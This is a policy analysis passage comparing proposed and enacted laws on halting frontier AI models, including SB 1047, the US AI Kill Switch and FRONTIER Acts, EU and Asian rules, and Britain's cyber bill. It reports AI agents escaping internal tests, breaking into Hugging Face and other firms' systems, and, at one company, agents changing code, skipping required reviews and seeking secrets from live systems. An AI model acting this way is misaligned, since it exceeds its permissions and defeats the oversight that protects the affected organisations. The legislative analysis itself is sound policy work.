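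Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The FRONTIER Act would also strengthen the indirect duty. Like SB 53, it would require large developers to comply with their own frameworks and let them change those frameworks if they published a justification. But a federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and an outside auditor would check compliance every year. A developer could then withdraw a promise to pause only if the federal minimum did not require one. The bill itself does not require frameworks to include such a promise.

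Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to undergo continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The table compares the three proposals that contain a power to stop a model. None of them is law.

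| | SB 1047, June 2024 version | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer be able to shut down? | Yes, before training begins | Yes, for hosted systems | No express duty |
| What could an order stop? | Training, the model and copies the developer controls | Outputs, user access or the whole system | Development, deployment or internal use |
| Who could give the order? | A court, at the Attorney General's request | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
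| On what grounds? | Harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, then 30% for later violations | $20 million a day for disobeying an order | $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an order |

In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), posted on 6 August, Lieu urged Congress to act quickly, arguing that the most advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation. As of 9 September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action on H.R. 9925 beyond its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass the bills before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors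 will have to reintroduce them.

### What federal law would leave to the states

Obernolte and Trahan want a single national standard. In June they released an earlier draft that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of state law the bill targets.

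A state could therefore lose the parts of its law that support the indirect duty to halt. Companies would instead owe the duty under federal law, with higher possible penalties. If Congress passed the pre-emption clause but weakened the rest of the bill, the indirect duty could disappear.

The pre-emption clause does not mention a duty to keep a shutdown capability. Such a duty is not obviously a form of disclosure, auditing or incident reporting, so California might still be able to revive that part of SB 1047. A developer would probably argue that the clause covers the duty anyway, since the state would need a test or report to check that the shutdown capability worked.

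### Who should hold the switch

The developer is usually the first to see that a model is misbehaving, and it knows which computers the model is running on. It can act within minutes, while a government department has to find out what has happened, consult other agencies and draft an order. These advantages are a good reason to require every developer to have a working shutdown switch, but a weaker reason to let the developer alone decide when to use it.

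A developer that pauses bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. In a June 2024 open letter, quoted in the committee's analysis of SB 1047, current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". A developer may also fail to recognise an attack as the work of its own model, as OpenAI did for four days in July. A government order would then help only if someone else had already traced the attack to the model.

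An official can override a company's commercial interest but can also make an expensive mistake. Both House bills let an order take effect before any court reviews it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could not normally review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The developer could ask for a hearing before the Commerce Department, which would have to show that it had adequate evidence. A hospital or power company that relied on the model would have no such hearing, though it might suffer more than the developer from a sudden stop.

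The Kill Switch Act takes more account of these users. The Department of Homeland Security would have to consider graduated measures when writing its rules, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The company would have to warn users, as far as practicable, that an order might affect them.

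The two bills would give the decision to different departments. Homeland Security would act through its cybersecurity agency, which is used to dealing with attacks in progress. The Commerce Department would have a new Under Secretary for AI Security and regular assessments from independent verifiers, so it should know more about a model before anything goes wrong. However, the Secretary of Commerce would only have to consult the Under Secretary and could reject the advice on whether to act.

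If Congress passed both bills as introduced, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act would allow federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under that Act or another law that expressly refers to its section on emergency orders. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to that section. Homeland Security might still be able to issue an order in response to an incident that had already happened, but a developer could challenge the order if the department's real concern was what the model would do next.

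Giving the power to one department would prevent contradictory orders to developers and stop an administration from avoiding the required findings by using a different agency. But nobody else in the federal government could act on those grounds if the Secretary of Commerce hesitated.

The two bills would be more useful together if Congress removed the conflict between them. The Kill Switch Act would ensure that developers of hosted systems have a kill switch, but it does not clearly cover training runs or systems never offered to customers. The FRONTIER Act covers both, but an order to stop would do little if the developer had never built or tested a way to obey it.

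Neither bill gives any right to the people or companies harmed by a runaway model. A company under attack could ask a Secretary for an order but could not compel one or appeal a refusal. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

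## Why so few laws outside the EU address loss of control

The table covers binding rules written specifically for AI and lists guidance and bills in the last column. A government might still use general powers, such as those over emergencies or exports, to act against a model that is out of control.

| Jurisdiction | Does binding AI law name loss of control? | Must developers respond to it? | Must they be able to shut a frontier model down? | Related guidance or bills |
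|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Only in a recital | Yes, as part of assessing and reducing systemic risk | Not expressly | Code of Practice |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Yes | They must report some incidents and follow their own frameworks | No | – |
| South Korea | No | They must monitor and respond to "safety accidents" | No | Ministry's safety guideline |
| Vietnam | Not in its main duties | They must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | Not expressly | – |
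| China | No | No specific duty | No | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 |
| Japan | No | No specific duty | No | Government guidance |
| UK | No general AI law | No | No | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
| India | No general AI law | No | No | Governance guidelines of 2025 |
| Brazil | No general AI law | No | No | Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate has passed |
| Canada | No general AI law | No | No | A bill that lapsed in January 2025 |

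The entries for China, Japan, India, Brazil and Canada follow the survey of national laws in Park's article, which covers the period up to early 2026. Japan's 2025 act promotes AI and relies on government guidance instead of penalties. China has binding rules on particular uses of AI but no general AI law. A Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The framework treats loss of control as a risk to prevent, but it is not legally binding on developers.

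Unlike most of the other jurisdictions, the EU makes developers assess and reduce the risk of losing control, and the Commission can fine them. But none of these jurisdictions expressly requires developers to keep a way to shut down a frontier model.

Legislators seldom record their reasons for leaving something out, so it is hard to explain why a law does not exist. Documents give some reasons for California, South Korea, India and the UK, but for most other countries the explanations below are inferences from what their governments did.

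### The data protection template

Many countries first regulated automated systems through data protection law, which applies to decisions about people. Their lawmakers may have kept thinking of AI risk in those terms.

This does not seem to be the main cause, because several places with a strong contest right also have rules on models. The EU, which wrote the template for the contest right, has both. California approved its rules on automated decisions on 22 September 2025, and SB 53, its law on models, became law a week later. South Korea also has both kinds of law. India and Japan left the contest right out of their data protection laws and have no binding rules on loss of control.

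The existing statutes of South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria would be of little use against a model that escaped human control because their drafters, following the template, were dealing with a different problem. But the template does not explain why those countries have not passed a second law to address loss of control.

### Countries without a frontier developer

A legislature might see little point in regulating an industry its country does not have. California fits this explanation well, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Most of the countries in the table that have no rules also fit it.

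The location of advanced AI developers does not fully explain which countries have laws on loss of control. South Korea's Article 32 for now mainly concerns American companies, and the EU's rules also apply largely to foreign developers. China has several developers of advanced models but no statute on losing control of them.

A country may have less power over AI developers if none are based there. In November 2026, the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, and that open-weight models are difficult to control after release. Britain could forbid a company to sell a model there, but it would struggle to stop a training run in California or recall a file that thousands of people had already downloaded. For a small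 country, imposing a duty to halt AI systems might therefore achieve little and still persuade some companies to sell elsewhere.

Ministers can also treat dependence on foreign developers as a reason to legislate. In an October speech reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that companies abroad develop much of the technology that will shape Britain's economy and public services. He called this a question of national security and "democratic power". A week later the government proposed a clause on AI incidents. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

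Dependence could still make a government cautious, because the United States has shown that it can cut off access. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said it could not check nationality in real time, and on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted most of the restrictions by the end of the month. No document shows that fear of losing access has stopped another country from regulating, but companies and governments outside the United States now have a reason to consider that risk.

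The episode also shows that a government can have a frontier model taken offline without any law on loss of control. The order was based on export controls, which govern who may receive a technology. They would not have helped anyone stop agents that had already escaped from a test.

### The veto of SB 1047 and the question of evidence

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California bill that would have required a shutdown capability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes his reasons. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences. But he insisted that any solution be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

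His veto message also objected to choosing models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not take into account whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. This is close to the reasoning behind the EU's rules for hiring tools, where the duties depend on what a system is for.

The point about size has some merit. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, makes a similar criticism of South Korea's Article 32. It argues that computing power does not reliably predict risk, and that Korea's safety institute should instead test models after companies deploy them in high-impact sectors. But neither alternative suits loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a law based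 on high-risk uses would not have covered them, and testing after deployment would have come too late.

The committee also quotes the International AI Safety Report on the difficulty of acting with limited evidence. Early safeguards might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but a government that waits might be unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities.

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert working group, which reported in June 2025. It argued that evidence need not be limited to harm that has already happened, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and allow outside assessment. Developers hold most of the information about how their models behave, so a legislature that waits for proof without requiring disclosure could wait a long time.

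The dispute over evidence therefore explains why California settled for disclosure and reporting better than it explains the lack of laws elsewhere.

India gives the clearest official statement that the evidence does not yet justify a law. Park quotes its governance guidelines of November 2025, which call a separate AI law "not needed given the current assessment of risks". The guidelines rely on existing law, including data protection, consumer protection and the criminal code. Those laws can deal with a person who uses an AI agent to commit a crime, but they are less suited to cases where an agent breaks into a computer without anyone intending it to. India published the guidelines eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, so its assessment of the risks may have changed since.

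South Korea legislated despite thin evidence. According to Park, the science ministry's top priority was to pass its law quickly, partly because the Korean public and media tend to blame the government when an accident happens and no law punishes anyone for it. A government that expects to be blamed has a reason to legislate before it knows how large a risk is, which may be why Korea accepted a bill that its own legislators considered unfinished.

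### Competition and trade

Concern about competition has weakened AI rules in several places. In the United States, President Trump withdrew a planned executive order on advanced AI in May 2026 over fears that it would hold back innovation. The version he signed on 2 June lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model before its release. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that this version shortened the access period from 90 days to 30 to meet industry concerns.

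The Trump administration has also tried to restrain the states. In 2025 it sought a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Park documents similar pressure on South Korea. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, wrote to the Korean government about the law in 2021 and again in 2025. In 2025 it asked the government not to require outside certification and to apply the duties for high-impact AI to systems, not to the models inside them. Park writes that the government considered these views carefully because of South Korea's alliance with the United States, the risk of trade disputes and the country's need for American technology.

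This shows that foreign companies were heard, but not that they changed the rules on loss of control. Their request about models and systems concerned high-impact AI, and Article 32 remained in the law. Its threshold was so high that it placed no burden on Korean developers. That may have made it easier to accept, though Park does not claim that this was the reason.

The EU's experience also counts against competition as a full explanation. The Commission proposed the digital omnibus after a report by Mario Draghi warned that digital regulation was damaging European competitiveness and Vice President J. D. Vance attacked the EU's approach at a summit in Paris. Yet the omnibus postponed the duties for hiring tools and left those for the most capable models in place. If worries about competition mainly discouraged rules about loss of control, we would expect the EU to have done the reverse.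 One plausible reason is that the rules for hiring tools affect many ordinary employers, whereas the model rules affect only a few very large developers.

The American bills face a similar argument about innovation. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the AI Kill Switch Act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also fears that companies would do only what the law demanded and stop competing to be safer. The article compares AI with commercial drones and says that years of approvals and paperwork have held drones back in the United States.

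Thierer's doubt about the government's speed is a weaker objection to requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability, and he accepts that they may sometimes need to switch off their own systems. The comparison with drones is weaker still, because the bill would not require developers to seek approval before releasing a model.

### Who wrote the laws

According to Park, the ministry that wrote Korea's AI law first regulated post and telecommunications, then extended its authority to internet providers and online platforms. A law covering AI in every industry would extend that authority again. Park calls the choice of such a law bureaucratic rent-seeking, meaning that the ministry pursued its own power at public expense, though he accepts that it also faced public pressure to act.

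The parliamentary committee that oversaw the work was not well placed to correct it. It also handles broadcasting, one of the most contested subjects in Korean politics. Eleven of its 20 members were former journalists, and only three had a background in science or technology.

The same ministry and committee produced Article 32, so this history does not explain a lack of rules on frontier models. Park links that article to the declarations governments issued at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul. The ministry was used to regulating telephone companies, but it could evidently borrow ideas about frontier AI from elsewhere.

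The explanation may fit China better. Park lists four sets of binding Chinese rules, on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued all four jointly with other agencies. A regulator responsible for what people see online would naturally start with content. Chinese scholars proposed a general AI law in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to pass.

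China has frontier developers and a government that readily intervenes in its technology industry, so neither a lack of companies to regulate nor a general dislike of regulation explains the gap. The regulator's mandate is a better explanation, and a wish to keep up with American companies may also matter. Both explanations are inferences, because Park's article describes the Chinese rules but doesn't examine how officials chose what the rules would cover.

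Canada's government introduced a general AI bill, but it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued, or formally closed, on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ends most unfinished government bills, whatever their subject. Brazil's bill had passed the Senate but was still before the Chamber of Deputies when Park wrote. In both countries, some of the delay may be weak evidence of attitudes to loss of control.

### Voluntary commitments and safety institutes

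Governments had already obtained promises from developers. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and South Korea's Naver and Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. On paper, this second promise goes further than any of the statutes in the table, but no regulator can enforce it.

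Several governments also set up institutes to test advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has an international reputation. A government that has both promises and its own experts may feel less need for a law. The UK fits this explanation well. In July 2024 its new government said it would seek to pass a law covering developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. Japan, Canada and India also have institutes and no binding rules on loss of control.

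A safety institute can support a law instead of replacing it. In South Korea, the act that contains Article 32 also provides for a safety institute, which was assigned to draft the guideline on that article. Britain could likewise have used its institute to give a regulator technical advice.

Voluntary arrangements also depend on other people's goodwill. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration blocked non-US testing bodies from examining frontier models. Narayan announced on 12 October that the British institute had resumed its tests, including a test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. During the interruption, the institute's expertise could not make up for its lack of access.

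The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also notes that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, learn of incidents or get a company to act when the two disagree about safety. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that each applies its own threshold and judges its own systems, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

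The documents show that Britain relied on voluntary cooperation, but not that it would have legislated without that cooperation, since the government could also have been worried about growth or its relations with Washington.

### What has changed since July 2026

Most of the laws in the table predate the summer of 2026, when the public learned that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. If legislators had ignored loss of control because it seemed hypothetical, we would expect them to have begun addressing it after July.

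SB 1047 contained a shutdown duty in 2024, and both the EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 named loss of control in 2025. Legislators could therefore understand the risk without an incident. Incidents more plausibly matter because they win votes for proposals that already exist.

The AI Kill Switch Act fits this claim. The bill names several forms of losing control, including a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights or altering its own safety restrictions. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, but the draft predates OpenAI's disclosure of the attack.

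Public opinion seems to have become more favourable to such bills. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted AI development to pause. The poll does not show how much of this concern came from the summer's incidents.

Even a developer has proposed a legal power to stop models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its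 developer's control.

This suggests that developers do not always oppose such powers, but the draft would also restrict those powers. It would override some state laws, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Baker Botts, a law firm, points out that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused damage on the scale the draft requires. A small incident could still matter as evidence, because the judge would have to consider what a model might do next, but the attack on Hugging Face might not have been enough by itself.

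Congress will probably not settle the matter soon. Democrats won both houses in November's elections, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote, though the question combined worries about rogue agents with worries about electricity bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for proposals ranging from kill switches to bans on superintelligence, but adds that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

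### Britain's new clause

Britain is a better test of timing because its government proposed amending a bill that was already before Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security rules for essential services. The amendment, proposed on 19 October, is meant to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow.

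Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the attack on Hugging Face is widely seen as the reason the House of Lords added AI agents to the bill. The clause applies when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. This suggests that the incidents brought loss of control into British legislation after three years of summits and research had failed to do so.

However, the clause lets the government gather information but not stop anything. Miller's company, HelmGuard, found its own AI agents changing colleagues' code and skipping required reviews. One tried to obtain secrets from live systems before the company's defences blocked it. Because nothing serious followed, any report under the bill would be voluntary. Miller also objects that a business cannot lose oversight it never had. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would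 cover, he said he might have to write to her.

The government treated loss of control as another cause of security incidents because the clause is part of a cyber security bill, which deals with attacks on organisations and reports of those attacks. Before the government tabled the amendment, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the plans placed no obligation on AI developers. She feared that reporting duties might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an attack. The government wants to inspect AI companies, which partly addresses her concern, but a power to inspect a developer does not oblige the developer to control its models.

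On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model, and called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It also proposed a new regulator, separate from the testing institute, that could pause high-risk training and tests, prohibit deployment and suspend services whose risks nobody could control. The regulator's powers would apply during development as well as after release, so they could have covered tests like OpenAI's.

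The government has not adopted the proposal. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he will seek an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also asked developers to be transparent and offered them independent testing by the institute. The announcement does not mention a British law that would require developers to accept the testing.
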